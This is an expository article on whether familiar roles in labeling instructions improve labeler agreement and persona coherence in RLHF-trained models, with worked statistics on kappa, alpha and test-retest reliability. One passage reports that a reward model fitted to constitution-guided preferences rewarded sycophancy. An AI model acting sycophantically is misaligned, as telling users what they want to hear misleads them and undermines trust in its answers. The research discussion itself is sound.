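# Familiar roles in labeling instructions: effects on labeler agreement and on the coherence of a model's persona

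## The question and the path from labels to model behavior

Developers of chat models such as ChatGPT and Claude shape part of the models' behavior with human judgments. They hire labelers (also called annotators or raters) to mark the better of two responses to the same message, then train the model to produce more responses like the preferred ones. Labelers' choices depend partly on their instructions. Abstract task instructions name qualities to judge by, such as helpfulness or honesty, without specifying a role. Other instructions appeal to a familiar role, such as a teacher or a family doctor. Most people already have some idea, called a role concept, of what a family doctor does, owes to patients and refuses to do. This raises the questions of whether a familiar role makes labelers agree more and whether a model trained on their labels behaves more like one consistent character.

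In one example item, a user who takes tablets for high blood pressure asks whether to stop, because the readings have been normal for months and the tablets make the user tired. One response is direct. It gives a schedule for cutting down the dose over two weeks and lists symptoms to watch for. The other is more cautious. It explains that the readings may be normal because of the tablets, asks which drug and dose the user takes, and advises the user not to change anything before talking to the prescriber.

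Labelers asked which response is more helpful could reasonably disagree, because the direct response answers the question and the cautious one may spare the user some harm. If they were asked which response is closer to what a good family doctor would say, more of them might choose the cautious one, since many people expect a doctor to ask about the drug before changing the dose. This is a guess about an invented example, and it could be wrong because some labelers may picture a good doctor as someone who gives a straight answer.

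*UltraMedical* (2024), a project on biomedical language models, used the abstract version of this task. A human expert reviewed 1,000 pairs of responses to clinical, exam and research questions. The instructions told the expert to choose the best response by three criteria, "honest", "helpful" and "harmless", and warned against favoring length. They described good answers without mentioning a doctor. Because only one expert reviewed the pairs, the review gives no measure of agreement between labelers.

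### From a label to a persona

A language model starts with pretraining, in which a neural network learns to predict the next token (a word or part of one) across a very large body of text. The text has many speakers, so the network learns to write in many voices. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) describes this as an ability to play different characters by predicting what each might say. After pretraining alone, a model given the message about the tablets might continue with a forum reply, a leaflet, or more questions from the same patient.

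Later training narrows the range. An early, well-documented example is InstructGPT, which OpenAI built from its pretrained model GPT-3 and described in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu et al., 2022). About 40 contractors did the labeling. They first wrote demonstrations for the model to imitate, and OpenAI trained GPT-3 on these, using about 13,000 prompts. The contractors then ranked between four and nine outputs for each of about 33,000 prompts. A ranking of nine outputs contains 36 comparisons, each of which records the better of two responses. OpenAI used the comparisons to train a reward model, a second network that scores a response to a prompt with a single number. In the last step, reinforcement learning, the language model answered about 31,000 prompts, the reward model scored the answers, and training moved the language model toward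 higher scores. A penalty kept it from drifting too far from the version trained on demonstrations. Nobody labeled anything in this step, so the contractors' rankings influenced it only through the scores.

The arithmetic of the reward model matters for the question about agreement. Training fits the scores so that the difference between them predicts how often labelers prefer one response to the other:

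P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

Suppose 60 of 100 labelers choose the cautious response about the tablets. For this item alone, the best-fitting gap between the two scores is ln(60/40), or about 0.4. If 90 choose it under a different instruction, the gap grows to ln(90/10), or about 2.2. The cautious response scores higher in both cases. Greater agreement strengthens the signal and lets a developer detect it with fewer labels, but it changes which response scores higher only if it changes which one the majority chooses.

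Some developers don't use a reward model. *How Humans Help LLMs* (2025) contrasts the pipeline above with direct preference optimization, which uses the same pairs to update the language model itself. With either method, a comparison carries very little information. *From Constitutions to Control* (2026) points out that preference labels show which response won but not why. A labeler may choose the cautious response because a good doctor would not change a dose without knowing the drug, but the stored label doesn't include that reasoning. A model trained on many such labels could learn to be careful about medicines, to ask questions in general, or to favor whatever surface feature the winning responses happened to share.

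Training other than comparisons also influences a model's behavior. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the usual name for the method behind InstructGPT, is now one part of post-training, which covers everything done after pretraining. The book *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes it alongside instruction tuning, which uses example responses, and reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, which uses tasks whose answers a program can check. Any effect of the labelers' instructions has to persist despite this other training.

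After post-training, a model normally answers as one character, the AI assistant, which is called its Assistant persona. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), in *The Persona Selection Model*, hold that post-training elicits and refines this persona from the many characters learned in pretraining. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) defines a persona as the traits, values and style that persist across the documents of one speaker. Someone with one persona can still write formally at work and casually to friends, because persona and situation together predict behavior. A model with a coherent persona could likewise be brisk about a cough and careful about blood-pressure tablets. It would be less coherent if, with the same medical facts, it urged caution when the user sounded worried but gave the two-week schedule when the user sounded confident.

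### Three things called a role

In research on labeling, "role" can mean the position a labeler takes, the position the labeler is told the model holds, or the persona the model shows. Evidence about one is easy to mistake for evidence about another.

Some labeling tasks ask annotators to judge from someone else's perspective. In the survey behind *Modeling Annotator Disagreement with Demographic-Aware Experts and Synthetic Perspectives* (2025), annotators read conversations in which a doctor discusses treatment with a man who has prostate cancer, then rated the doctor's respectfulness and other qualities as if they were the patient. Such a perspective can be hard to adopt. *EMPA* (2026), a project on evaluating empathy in models, reports a pilot in which annotators tried to respond as assigned personas and disagreed substantially, mainly because they could not reliably adopt unfamiliar ones,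 such as elite climbers and people with rare diseases. Their ratings became role-play based on stereotypes. *From Feelings to Metrics* (2026) describes a related difficulty in judging on behalf of a particular user, whose preferences the annotator may not share. Both results fit the idea that familiarity helps, but neither paper compares a familiar role with an abstract instruction. Both also concern the perspective the labeler takes, whereas the family doctor in the running example is a standard for the response.

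That standard is a role assigned to the model. The labeler doesn't take on the role, but asks whether the response is what a doctor would say. Anthropic's early instructions, described in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022), contain something similar. They mostly let workers interpret "helpful" as they saw fit, but the longer version adds that the assistant should help as "a friend or subject-expert" would. A friend and an expert might well disagree about the tablets. The workers also wrote the user's side of each conversation, so they judged as the person asking for help while holding the model to the standard of a friend or an expert.

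The model's final persona is also separate from any role the labelers had in mind. A developer can have labelers judge medical answers by a doctor's standard but release an assistant that never presents itself as a doctor. The developer can also prompt a finished model to speak as a family doctor even if no labeler was thinking of one.

Real instructions also combine roles with criteria. For the final evaluations of InstructGPT, OpenAI gave its contractors long definitions of "helpful", "truthful" and "harmless". In borderline cases, they were to choose the output they would rather receive from a customer assistant who was trying to help. Truthfulness and harmlessness usually came first in these evaluations. The contractors could prefer a much more helpful output that was slightly less truthful or harmless, but only outside high-stakes domains such as medical advice. When they labeled the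 training data, however, they put helpfulness to the user above truthfulness and harmlessness. They could therefore have preferred the direct response about the tablets in training and rejected it in the same comparison in evaluation, without changing their idea of a customer assistant.

The agreement rates published by these projects don't show which kind of instruction works better. Ouyang and colleagues report that their training labelers agreed with each other 72.6% of the time. Bai and colleagues found about 63% agreement between Anthropic's researchers and its workers. OpenAI screened its contractors partly for agreement with researchers, while Anthropic did not filter on agreement, and the two projects used different prompts. Both sets of instructions included a role, so neither project offers a comparison with instructions that had none.

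### Two claims that can come apart

The hope placed in familiar roles rests on two claims. The agreement claim is that labelers agree more often when given a familiar role than when given an abstract instruction. The coherence claim is that the trained model behaves more coherently, either because the labels are more consistent or because of the role itself. If consistency is the cause, any method of getting labelers to agree would work as well as a role. The role itself can have an effect only if information about it reaches the model, and a label that records only which response the labeler preferred carries little of that information.

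The agreement claim could hold while the coherence claim fails, because labelers agree or disagree on individual items, while coherence depends on how responses to many items fit together. Suppose labelers judge medical questions by what a family doctor would say, contract questions by what a lawyer would say, and messages about grief by what an old friend would say. They might agree very well on each item and still train a model whose values shift with the topic.

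An instruction can also fail to shape what a reward model learns from the labels. In an experiment in *From Constitutions to Control*, Gemma, a language model from Google, gave preferences guided by the constitution that Anthropic wrote to describe how Claude should behave. The constitution explicitly discourages sycophancy, or telling users what they want to hear, but the reward model fitted to Gemma's preferences gave sycophancy a positive weight. The judge was a model and the instruction was a long document, so the result does not transfer directly to people who label with a doctor in mind. It does show that the content of an instruction is poor evidence of what a reward model will learn from labels made under it.

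Agreement can also rise for reasons unrelated to any role. In *NepPlural* (2026), three language models labeled Nepali comments about migration. Their kappa, a measure of agreement corrected for chance, averaged 0.17 when they received the comments in batches. It reached 0.72, higher than among native speakers, when they received the comments one at a time with the same instructions. Several features of the procedure changed together, so batching alone may not explain the rise. A fair test of a familiar role would have to hold such details fixed.

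The coherence claim can also hold, at least in its outcome, without the agreement claim, because developers can shape a persona without human comparisons. In *Open Character Training*, Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues (2025) wrote constitutions for 11 example personas, including a humorous one, a deeply caring one and a malevolent one. They trained three openly available models on synthetic data built from these constitutions and measured clear, broad changes in character. These changes did not depend on whether human labelers would have agreed about what a caring assistant says.

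*Story Imprinting* (2026) reports that models fine-tuned on stories about human characters can transfer those characters' traits to the Assistant. This is some reason to think that a role can also reach a model through training text that portrays it, even though a comparison would not record it. The result is weaker evidence for coherence, because many of the transferred traits were arbitrary quirks, such as mentioning crows after an unrelated trigger, and a model can acquire such a quirk without acquiring a character to go with it.

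### The missing test

A direct test would randomly assign labelers to the abstract instruction or the familiar role, give both groups the same pairs of responses, train one copy of a model on each set of labels, and compare how coherently the two copies behave. No published study appears to do this. There is only separate evidence on how instructions affect labels, how labels affect the training signal, and how training affects the persona, so any conclusion about the whole path is an inference across these steps.

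Two studies follow a change of instruction past the labels and into a trained model, though neither involves a familiar role or a persona. In *Judging facts, judging norms*, Balagopalan, Madras and colleagues (2023) collected labels for 2,000 items in each of four settings, such as photographs of clothing under an invented dress code. One group of labelers marked whether factual features were present, for instance high skin exposure, and the researchers used these marks to infer whether the item broke the rule. Another group read the rule and judged violations directly. Twenty people labeled each item under each instruction. The share of labelers whose answers implied a violation differed between the groups by about 10 to 20 percentage points on average, and was usually higher in the factual group. Classifiers trained on the factual labels found too many violations. Using these labels reduced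 accuracy about as much as discarding 50 to 95% of the data. The framing of a labeling task can therefore affect a model's output, at least for classifiers that give yes-or-no answers.

Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, come closer to the full design, because they changed only the question labelers were asked and followed the effect through to behavior. Their participants compared routes taken by a delivery vehicle on a grid. One group of nine was asked "Which path do you prefer?", a second group of nine was asked which path had better immediate outcomes, and a third was asked which path reflected better decision-making. The researchers designed each reworded question to bring preferences closer to a different mathematical model of how people choose. Both moved preferences in the intended direction, but the effects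 were small, and only the effect of the question about immediate outcomes was statistically significant. Reward functions learned from answers to the reworded questions led to near-optimal driving more often than those learned from answers to the plain one. In a follow-up where chance affected the vehicle's movements, neither rewording significantly shifted preferences toward its intended model, and one significantly shifted them toward the model the other was meant to favor. Rewording a question can therefore change what a system learns in a direction its designers did not choose. A familiar role such as doctor brings in far more than a change of wording does, including each labeler's own beliefs about doctors.

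## How agreement is measured and why preference labels disagree

A familiar role can raise agreement between labelers on one measure and lower it on another. The simplest measure is percent agreement, the share of items to which two labelers give the same label. Two labelers would agree on some items even if both guessed, and Cohen's kappa is the usual two-labeler correction for this chance agreement.

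Suppose two labelers judge the same 100 pairs of medical answers. In each pair, answer A is more cautious and answer B is more direct.

| | Labeler 2 chooses A | Labeler 2 chooses B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labeler 1 chooses A | 45 | 15 | 60 |
| Labeler 1 chooses B | 10 | 30 | 40 |
| Total | 55 | 45 | 100 |

The labelers agree on 75 pairs, so observed agreement is 0.75. If they kept to their overall rates but chose at random, both would pick A in 0.60 × 0.55 = 0.33 of the pairs and both would pick B in 0.40 × 0.45 = 0.18. Chance agreement is therefore 0.51. Kappa is the agreement beyond chance, as a fraction of the most that was possible:

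kappa = (observed − chance) / (1 − chance) = (0.75 − 0.51) / (1 − 0.51) ≈ 0.49

Now suppose both labelers are asked what a good family doctor would say, and both lean heavily toward caution. They both choose A in 80 pairs and B in 4. They disagree on the other 16, with each choosing A in 8 of them. Percent agreement rises to 84%, but each labeler now chooses A 88% of the time, so chance agreement rises to about 0.79 and kappa falls to about 0.24. The labelers give the same label more often but hardly agree about which pairs call for a direct answer.

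Real data can be even more lopsided. In one check for *PairPref* (2026), a benchmark on when a model should use a remembered preference, one annotator accepted all 200 items and the other accepted 199. They agreed on 99.5% of items, but their kappa was 0 because two people accepting items at those rates would agree that often by chance. The effect was milder in *BLUEPRINT Rebuilding a Legacy* (2026), a project on searching engineering documents. Two pairs of raters had almost the same percent agreement, 76.7% and 77.2%, but kappas of 0.51 and 0.36, which imply chance agreement of about 0.52 and 0.64.

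The problem is smaller in most preference data, where A and B are only positions on a screen. If the order is random, each position is chosen about half the time, so chance agreement is about 0.5 and kappa is roughly 2p − 1, where p is the proportion of items on which the labelers agree.

### Measures for more labelers and for scores

Cohen's kappa covers two labelers. Fleiss' kappa is a related measure for several labelers per item. Krippendorff's alpha also copes with missing labels and with scales on which some disagreements are worse than others:

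alpha = 1 − (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance)

For the table above, alpha pools all 200 labels, of which 115 are A and 85 are B. Two labels drawn at random from that pool differ 49.1% of the time. The labelers differed 25% of the time, so alpha is 1 − 0.25/0.491, or about 0.49. With scores from 1 to 5, the same formula can weight a disagreement between 1 and 5 more heavily than one between 4 and 5.

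The intraclass correlation is another measure for numerical scores. In its simplest form it is the share of the variation in scores that comes from differences between responses:

intraclass correlation = variance between responses / (variance between responses + variance between labelers on the same response)

If these variances are 1.5 and 0.5, the correlation is 0.75. Some versions of the correlation treat a constant gap between labelers, such as one always scoring a point higher than another, as disagreement, while others ignore it. All versions fall when the responses are similar in quality, even if the labelers' habits stay the same.

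Kraus and Kroll (2025), in *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment*, advise against relying on percent agreement and recommend alpha when not every labeler sees every item. Harvey, Koenecke and Kizilcec (2026), in *Data Annotation as Measurement*, reviewed 132 publications on annotation quality and interviewed ten researchers who had worked on annotation teams. They found no clear rule for choosing among the many coefficients and no clear threshold for good agreement.

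### How often labelers agree

Agreement on which of two responses is better has stayed near 72% for years. In OpenAI's *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), hired labelers agreed with each other 72% of the time on the training data. InstructGPT's training labelers agreed about as often. A second group of labelers hired for InstructGPT, who took no screening test and produced no training data, agreed with each other 77.3% of the time.

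For *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026), three experts compared each of 5,651 pairs of research reports. They agreed 71.4% of the time, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.428. Agreement varied by topic, from a kappa of 0.503 for law and regulation to 0.348 for the arts.

Professional experience does not guarantee a higher rate of agreement. *GDPval* (2025), a benchmark built from real work tasks, had experts compare pieces of work from their own occupation. They agreed 71% of the time, even though they spent more than an hour on the average comparison and did not have to imagine what a good professional would produce. They might have agreed more or less under other instructions, but the result is a reason not to expect a familiar role to bring labelers close to unanimity.

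Agreement rates vary more across different tasks. In *STATe-of-Thoughts* (2026), people judged which of two arguments was more persuasive and agreed only 56% of the time. In *Can the Environment Speak for Itself?* (2026), which concerns conversations with people who have dementia, Fleiss' kappa was 0.52 overall but 0.78 when the two systems were easier to tell apart. In *MKA* (2026), a benchmark of professional tasks, raters checked work against specific pass-or-fail criteria and agreed 99.8% of the time. When a developer can write criteria that precise, they are a strong alternative to naming a familiar role in the labeling instructions.

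### When labelers disagree with themselves

A labeler may also choose differently when shown the same pair again a few days later. Researchers call consistency across such repeats test-retest reliability, and it limits how much labelers can agree with each other.

Suppose labeler 1 would choose the cautious response about the blood-pressure tablets 90% of the time and labeler 2 would choose it 60% of the time. Labeler 1 gives the same answer twice with probability 0.9² + 0.1² = 0.82, and labeler 2 does so with probability 0.6² + 0.4² = 0.52. Their average self-agreement is therefore 0.67. They agree with each other with probability 0.9 × 0.6 + 0.1 × 0.4 = 0.58. The gap of 0.09 is the square of the difference between 0.9 and 0.6. The same relation holds for any two probabilities, as long as each answer is independent of the others.

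Two labelers therefore can't agree with each other more often than they agree, on average, with themselves. An instruction can raise agreement to that limit by bringing their leanings together. To raise it further, the instruction has to make each labeler more consistent. A role might do that if it gives people a steadier standard than "helpful" does, but an experiment would need to show labelers the same items more than once to detect the effect.

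Few researchers collect repeat labels from the same annotators. Harvey and colleagues cite a count by Abercrombie and colleagues in which only 56 of more than 80,000 papers in an archive of language research reported test-retest reliability. In *Beyond Consensus*, a survey of research on annotator disagreement, Xu and Jurgens (2026) report that Abercrombie and colleagues also found annotators gave inconsistent answers about 25% of the time across four language tasks.

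A small test on preference comparisons found slightly less consistency. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people returned after three days and judged 75 pairs of responses again. They preferred the same response 68% of the time. The rate was 73.9% when they had first called one response much better and 58.6% when they had called it slightly better. The participants were judging answers to their own questions, so unfamiliarity with the user's wishes can't explain the changes.

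Some judgments are more consistent. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), annotators rated pairs of responses on a five-point scale for form, for meaning, and overall. When they rated the same pairs in reversed order after a long delay, their ratings changed by only 0.21 to 0.33 points on average.

Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that many labels don't record real preferences. They examined two datasets with 100-point scales. In PRISM, people score models' responses in conversation, and in PluriHarms they score how harmful a prompt is. The researchers looked for pairs of similar prompts that the same person had rated. They counted prompts as similar if their vector representations had a cosine similarity (1 for vectors that point the same way) of at least 0.9 in PRISM or 0.7 in PluriHarms. Two scores conflicted if they were at least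 15 points apart. The median annotator gave conflicting scores to 56.4% of such pairs in PRISM and 36.7% in PluriHarms.

These rates probably overstate how often people contradict themselves. Of the 136 conflicting PRISM pairs in the main analysis, only 44 had the same prompt, response and model. In most of the others, the responses differed, and two answers to the same question can deserve different scores. The paper also reports overall PRISM conflict rates of 19.9% for 683 pairs in the main analysis and 54.9% for about 44,000 pairs in a robustness check.

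The PluriHarms comparison uses seven pairs of prompts. The researchers judged that the two prompts in four of the pairs differ in harmfulness, for example because one asks for more graphic detail. The three pairs they judged equivalent give a cleaner test. Across 281 comparisons, the two scores were within 15 points of each other 70.8% of the time and more than 30 points apart 16.7% of the time.

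Some of the reversals are still hard to explain as preferences. One person scored the same exchange of greetings 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. Ghafouri and colleagues classified 25 of the 44 exact repeats as non-attitudes, meaning answers from people who have no opinion. They classified another 14 as constructed preferences, which people form on the spot from whatever seems important at the time. One annotator gave 87 and then 54 to a neutral reply about whether Kanye West is a good role model, perhaps because it seemed balanced on one occasion and evasive on the other. A role might make judgments like that one more consistent by establishing which consideration matters, but it is unlikely to give anyone a stable opinion about a greeting.

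### The same items in a different format

Dsouza and Kovatchev (2025), in *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning*, investigated whether disagreement comes from the items, the task or the annotators. They took 720 items from Anthropic's early preference data, half about helpfulness and half about harmlessness. Each item had a conversation and two possible responses. Thirty-three graduate students labeled the items in two formats, at different times and in a different order. In one format they scored each response separately from 1 to 5. In the other they chose the better response, or neither, and said how much better it was. Two students labeled each item, and the instructions deliberately left "quality" undefined.

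The format made little difference to overall agreement. When students compared the responses directly, they made the same choice 59% of the time, with a kappa of 0.40. When the researchers inferred choices from the separate scores, the figures were 54% and 0.38. Both kappas give partial credit when one student had no preference. But only about a quarter of the items with large disagreements in one format also had them in the other. The students' own choices matched across formats just 60% of the time, hardly more often than they matched another student's.

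Dsouza and Kovatchev conclude that very few items are ambiguous under every condition, and that disagreement depends mostly on the task format and the choice of annotators. They compared people with language models, but did not compare different groups of people. The models had at most 8 billion parameters, and the models' disagreements were on almost entirely different items from the students'.

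Each student did each task only once, which weakens the conclusion about format. Some or all of the changes might have appeared even if the students had repeated the old format. With only two labels per item, a single careless answer can also make a clear item look ambiguous. The experiment does show that a change to the task can move disagreements to other items while leaving the agreement rate almost unchanged. A comparison of a role with an abstract instruction could miss such a shift if it reported only the rate.

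### Sources of disagreement and what a role could change

Some disagreement comes from labeler error. A tired labeler may miss that the direct response about the tablets gives a schedule for stopping them. The people Harvey and colleagues interviewed mostly described errors as honest mistakes caused by fatigue or by shortcuts such as judging from keywords. Training, feedback and shorter sessions address these causes more directly than a role in the instructions does.

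When a task is unclear, even careful labelers can follow the same instruction and still disagree. Ghafouri and colleagues point out that "helpful" may mean informative to one person, emotionally supportive to another and practical to a third. Each may apply their own meaning consistently, so showing them the same item twice would not reveal the problem. Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, adds that labelers may not know whose standard to apply. An instruction to check that outputs are helpful, truthful and harmless leaves open whether they should follow company policy, their community's standards or their own sense of the words. Coyne suggests that this partly explains low agreement but doesn't test the idea.

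A role could help most here because it names a standard. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), an early OpenAI project, gives some idea of how much a shared understanding of the task helps. The researchers, who had that understanding, agreed with each other about 60% of the time when choosing the best of four texts, where guessing would have given 25%. They agreed with their hired labelers only 38% of the time on one task and 46% on another. Discussion can remove much of the remaining disagreement. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, researchers agreed about 65% of the time on the hardest comparisons and about 95% on comparisons they had talked over, though some of that increase may come from one person giving way to another.

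Labelers may also lack information that no instruction can supply. The message about the tablets doesn't name the drug or the dose, so one labeler may imagine a drug that is safe to taper and another may imagine one that isn't. The doctor role can't supply these details, but it may suggest asking for them. Labelers could then agree on the cautious response without knowing any more about the patient.

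Finally, labelers may understand everything and still disagree because they give considerations different weight. One may care more about the patient's right to decide, and another about avoiding a stroke. Labelers told to judge as a doctor would are supposed to use a doctor's priorities instead of their own. If both do, agreement rises even though neither has changed their mind, and the labels no longer show that their views differ.

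Developers can confuse these sources of disagreement, which need different remedies. Harvey and colleagues describe research in which annotation managers treated widespread disagreement as error and refused to pay large numbers of annotators, although the more likely cause was an unclear task or missing information.

### Agreement without validity

High agreement doesn't guarantee accuracy, because labelers can all give the same wrong answer. But disagreement limits how accurate they can be on average. If each item has one correct answer and two labelers give different answers on 25% of items, at least one of them is wrong on each of those items, so their average accuracy can't exceed 87.5%.

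Kraus and Kroll retell the cautionary case of a UCLA team that sorted television programs by how violent they were and worked hard to make its coders agree. The coders did agree, but the scheme put *America's Funniest Home Videos* in the same category as the crime drama *Walker, Texas Ranger*, which few viewers would accept.

Raising agreement can also discard information. Harvey and colleagues interviewed a researcher who studied gender stereotypes in trial transcripts. The researcher's team found it easier to agree when it coded longer passages, but it then counted an insinuation about a woman once when it had been made three times. The count therefore missed the repetition, which was part of what made the insinuation harmful.

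A doctor role could fail in a similar way. Labelers might share the assumption that doctors always recommend an appointment, and so prefer that response even for a common cold, when many real doctors would simply answer the question. Agreement would rise as the labels moved further from what good doctors say. A developer could detect the error by having practicing family doctors judge a sample of the same items, but not by measuring agreement among the labelers.

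For subjective tasks, Kraus and Kroll recommend replacing detailed definitions with "primitive concepts", which most people understand but can't define precisely. The good family doctor may be such a concept, although they don't discuss roles. They recommend these concepts for the sake of validity, and expect reasonable people to disagree when applying them. They regard a scheme strict enough to prevent that disagreement as a distortion. On this view, a familiar role could be worth using even if it didn't raise agreement.

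### When a developer should want agreement

Whether disagreement is a fault depends on what labelers are meant to contribute. Coyne distinguishes three models of their role. Under the extension model, labelers apply the developer's judgment to cases the developer has no time to decide. Under the evidence model, they provide information about something independent of the developer, either a fact or what a community believes. Under the authority model, they have some right to decide how the system behaves because they represent the public.

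All of these questions can come up in the tablets example. Labelers who are asked "Which response fits our policy on medical advice?" are providing extension. The developer's view determines the answer, so if they disagree, some of them have misread the policy. Labelers who are asked "Is this schedule safe?" are providing evidence about a fact. Coyne puts the accuracy of advice on medication doses in this category and would choose labelers for their expertise. Agreement is a reasonable check in both cases, because the labels have one standard to match.

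Answering "Would most patients find this reply condescending?" requires evidence about a community's views. If 30% would and 70% would not, that split is the answer, and training labelers until they agreed would erase it. Answering "Should an assistant be allowed to give such schedules at all?" may require someone with authority to decide, if reasonable people differ on it and the public has a stake. Coyne advises against using agreement as a check for either kind of question.

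The instruction to choose what a good family doctor would say could fit more than one category. It could ask for evidence about professional standards, in which case the labelers should be doctors, or at least people who know what doctors do. It could also ask what the public expects of a doctor, in which case the labelers should be a representative sample of lay people, and their disagreements matter. A developer who chose the role as product policy is also partly using extension. Coyne allows this mixture when the developer wants labelers to track some outside standard. But the developer still has to decide which standard, because two groups of labelers could each agree strongly among themselves and give different answers from each other.

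Coyne recommends splitting the task into separate qualities, such as factual accuracy and style, and choosing labelers, instructions and checks for each. Coyne acknowledges that this does not settle how to weigh the qualities when they conflict.

### Disagreement as noise or information

The older approach treats disagreement as noise around one true label. Developers take a majority vote, or estimate each labeler's error rate and give less weight to the unreliable ones. Xu and Jurgens describe a shift toward methods that predict what each labeler, or each group, would say. Supporters of the newer methods argue that a majority vote can discard the views of a minority with good reasons, and that a model trained on the result then learns one group's view as if everyone shared it.

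For *Hidden Consensus*, a study in Malaysia, Chua, Lee and colleagues (2026) had twenty participants judge responses to prompts about local issues. Each prompt had three responses, and three participants marked each response acceptable or not instead of choosing a winner. For 85 of the 107 prompts (79%), at least two responses were acceptable to a majority. Keeping only the most accepted response would have discarded other acceptable ones. The researchers illustrate this danger with the date of the country's independence, which is 1957 if the question is about Malaya and 1963 if it is about the formation of Malaysia.

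The 79% is weaker evidence of a plurality of views than it appears. Participants accepted 65% of all responses. If they had judged each response independently and at random at that rate, about 80% of prompts would still have had two or more responses with majority support. The 79% could therefore also reflect leniency or guesswork. The written reasons are better evidence, since some participants defended the discarded responses on coherent local grounds. One acceptable response can still be better than another, so preferring a single winner isn't necessarily a mistake.

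Ghafouri and colleagues reply more generally that some disagreement doesn't reflect anyone's views. A method that preserves every label would therefore preserve the random scores for greetings along with real differences in values. They also doubt that such noise averages out. In PluriHarms, the less consistent half of the annotators gave harm scores about 13 points lower than the more consistent half. However, Ghafouri and colleagues measure inconsistency by how much a person's scores vary within a theme, so people who distinguish mild prompts from severe ones may count as inconsistent.

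Giving labelers the same items twice can settle part of this dispute. If two labelers each give the same answer both times but disagree with each other, they are not guessing. In a worked example from Ghafouri and colleagues, repeating 5% of the items adds $250 to a $5,000 labeling budget. Repeats can't show whether such labelers hold different values or only read "helpful" differently. Finding that out requires asking them what they took the instruction to mean.

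## Why a familiar role might make labelers agree

An instruction to choose the "more helpful" response about the blood-pressure tablets leaves labelers to decide how to weigh a clear answer against the risk of harm. The argument for a familiar role is that they can settle such questions from memory. When they read "family doctor", they recall their role concept, which includes priorities that the instruction doesn't state, such as putting the patient's safety before convenience, and limits, such as never changing the dose of an unknown drug. If labelers hold roughly the same concept, they settle the questions in the same way, and more of them choose the cautious response.

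Each step of this argument can fail. Labelers may picture different doctors, or picture the same doctor and still disagree about which response that doctor would give. They may also share a wrong idea of doctors. Labelers also draw on memory when they interpret abstract instructions. Fleeson, Zirkel and Smith (1995), in *Mental representations of trait categories and their influences on person perception*, found that people largely share their ideas of which acts belong to which character traits. A word like "honest" therefore already gives labelers something in common, so a role helps them agree only if it gives them more in common than the word does.

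Few experiments test roles in labeling itself, but psychologists have spent decades studying how far people share concepts and what makes their judgments converge.

### Two ways for agreement to rise

A small calculation shows what a role could change. Suppose a labeler chooses the cautious response whenever the following sum is above zero:

judgment = m + personal difference + random error

Here m is the margin by which the cautious response wins under the standard that labelers have in common. The personal difference is the gap between that standard and the labeler's own, and it stays the same if the labeler sees the pair again. The random error changes every time. Assume that the last two terms are independent and follow bell curves centered on zero, and let s be the standard deviation of their sum. A labeler then chooses the cautious response with probability F(m/s), where F is the normal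 distribution function. Two labelers agree if they both choose it or both reject it:

P(agree) = F(m/s)² + (1 − F(m/s))²

Suppose the margin is 1 and the variance is 3 for personal differences and 1 for error. The total variance is then 4, so s is 2. Each labeler chooses the cautious response with probability F(0.5), or 0.69, and two labelers agree with probability 0.57.

A role could raise agreement by bringing labelers' personal standards closer together. If it cuts the variance of personal differences from 3 to 1, agreement rises to 0.64. It could also leave those differences unchanged but shift all labelers toward the cautious response. If the margin in favor of that response grows from 1 to 2, agreement rises to 0.73.

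| | Margin | Variance of personal differences | Share choosing the cautious response | Agreement with each other | Agreement with themselves |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abstract instruction | 1 | 3 | 69% | 0.57 | 0.80 |
| Role narrows personal differences | 1 | 1 | 76% | 0.64 | 0.75 |
| Role widens the margin | 2 | 3 | 84% | 0.73 | 0.86 |
| Role favors the other response | −2 | 3 | 16% | 0.73 | 0.86 |

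In this example, the larger rise in agreement occurs even though labelers' personal standards are no closer together. The role only makes this pair easier to judge. It could also lead labelers to choose the worse response. If the cautious response is better but the role moves the margin to −2, agreement is again 0.73, although only 16% of labelers choose the better response. Higher agreement therefore doesn't show that the role was the right one.

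The last column gives the chance that a labeler makes the same choice twice, calculated by keeping the personal difference fixed and drawing a new error each time. Narrower personal differences make labelers agree more with each other but slightly less with themselves, because strong personal leanings helped keep each of them consistent. A wider margin increases both kinds of agreement. Repeat labels could therefore help a developer distinguish the two effects, provided the role doesn't also change the amount of random error, but they wouldn't show whether the role is a good one.

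The formula also implies that a role might not always raise agreement. When the margin is zero, agreement is 0.5 however similar the labelers' standards are, so reducing personal differences does little for the closest pairs. If labelers have very different ideas of the role, it could make their standards differ more. Raising the variance of personal differences from 3 to 8 in the first row lowers agreement to 0.53.

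An experiment by McCloskey and Glucksberg (1978), reported in *Natural categories*, supports the idea that disagreement depends on the margin. In two sessions, 30 students decided whether each of 540 items belonged to a category. The students agreed that a chair is furniture and a cucumber isn't, and they gave the same answers both times. On intermediate items such as bookends, they disagreed with each other and often changed their own answers between sessions.

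### How much of a concept people share

People seem to have fairly stable personal versions of common concepts. When the psychologist Lawrence Barsalou compared individuals' ratings of how typical items were of their categories, the average correlation between two people ranged from 0.30 to 0.60 across 20 groups, as Scott (2003) reports in *Some New Evidence for Concept Stability*. The same person's ratings on two occasions correlated at about 0.80. Early research had seemed to show that people hold nearly identical concepts, because ratings of how typical a robin or a penguin is as a bird produced correlations of about 0.9. But those correlations compared the averages of whole groups, in which individual differences largely cancel out.

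Scott isn't troubled by the differences between people, because average ratings can still predict how people behave in other tasks. That is a fair defense of the research on categories, but it is less reassuring for a developer who collects one label per pair and so has no average.

Some of the variation follows a pattern. *When Intensions Do not Map Onto Extensions* (Hampton and Passanisi, 2015) describes earlier research that grouped people by what they counted as a sport. One group accepted darts, chess and billiards about 80% of the time and hiking only 40%. Another group did the reverse. Labelers' ideas of a good family doctor might divide similarly.

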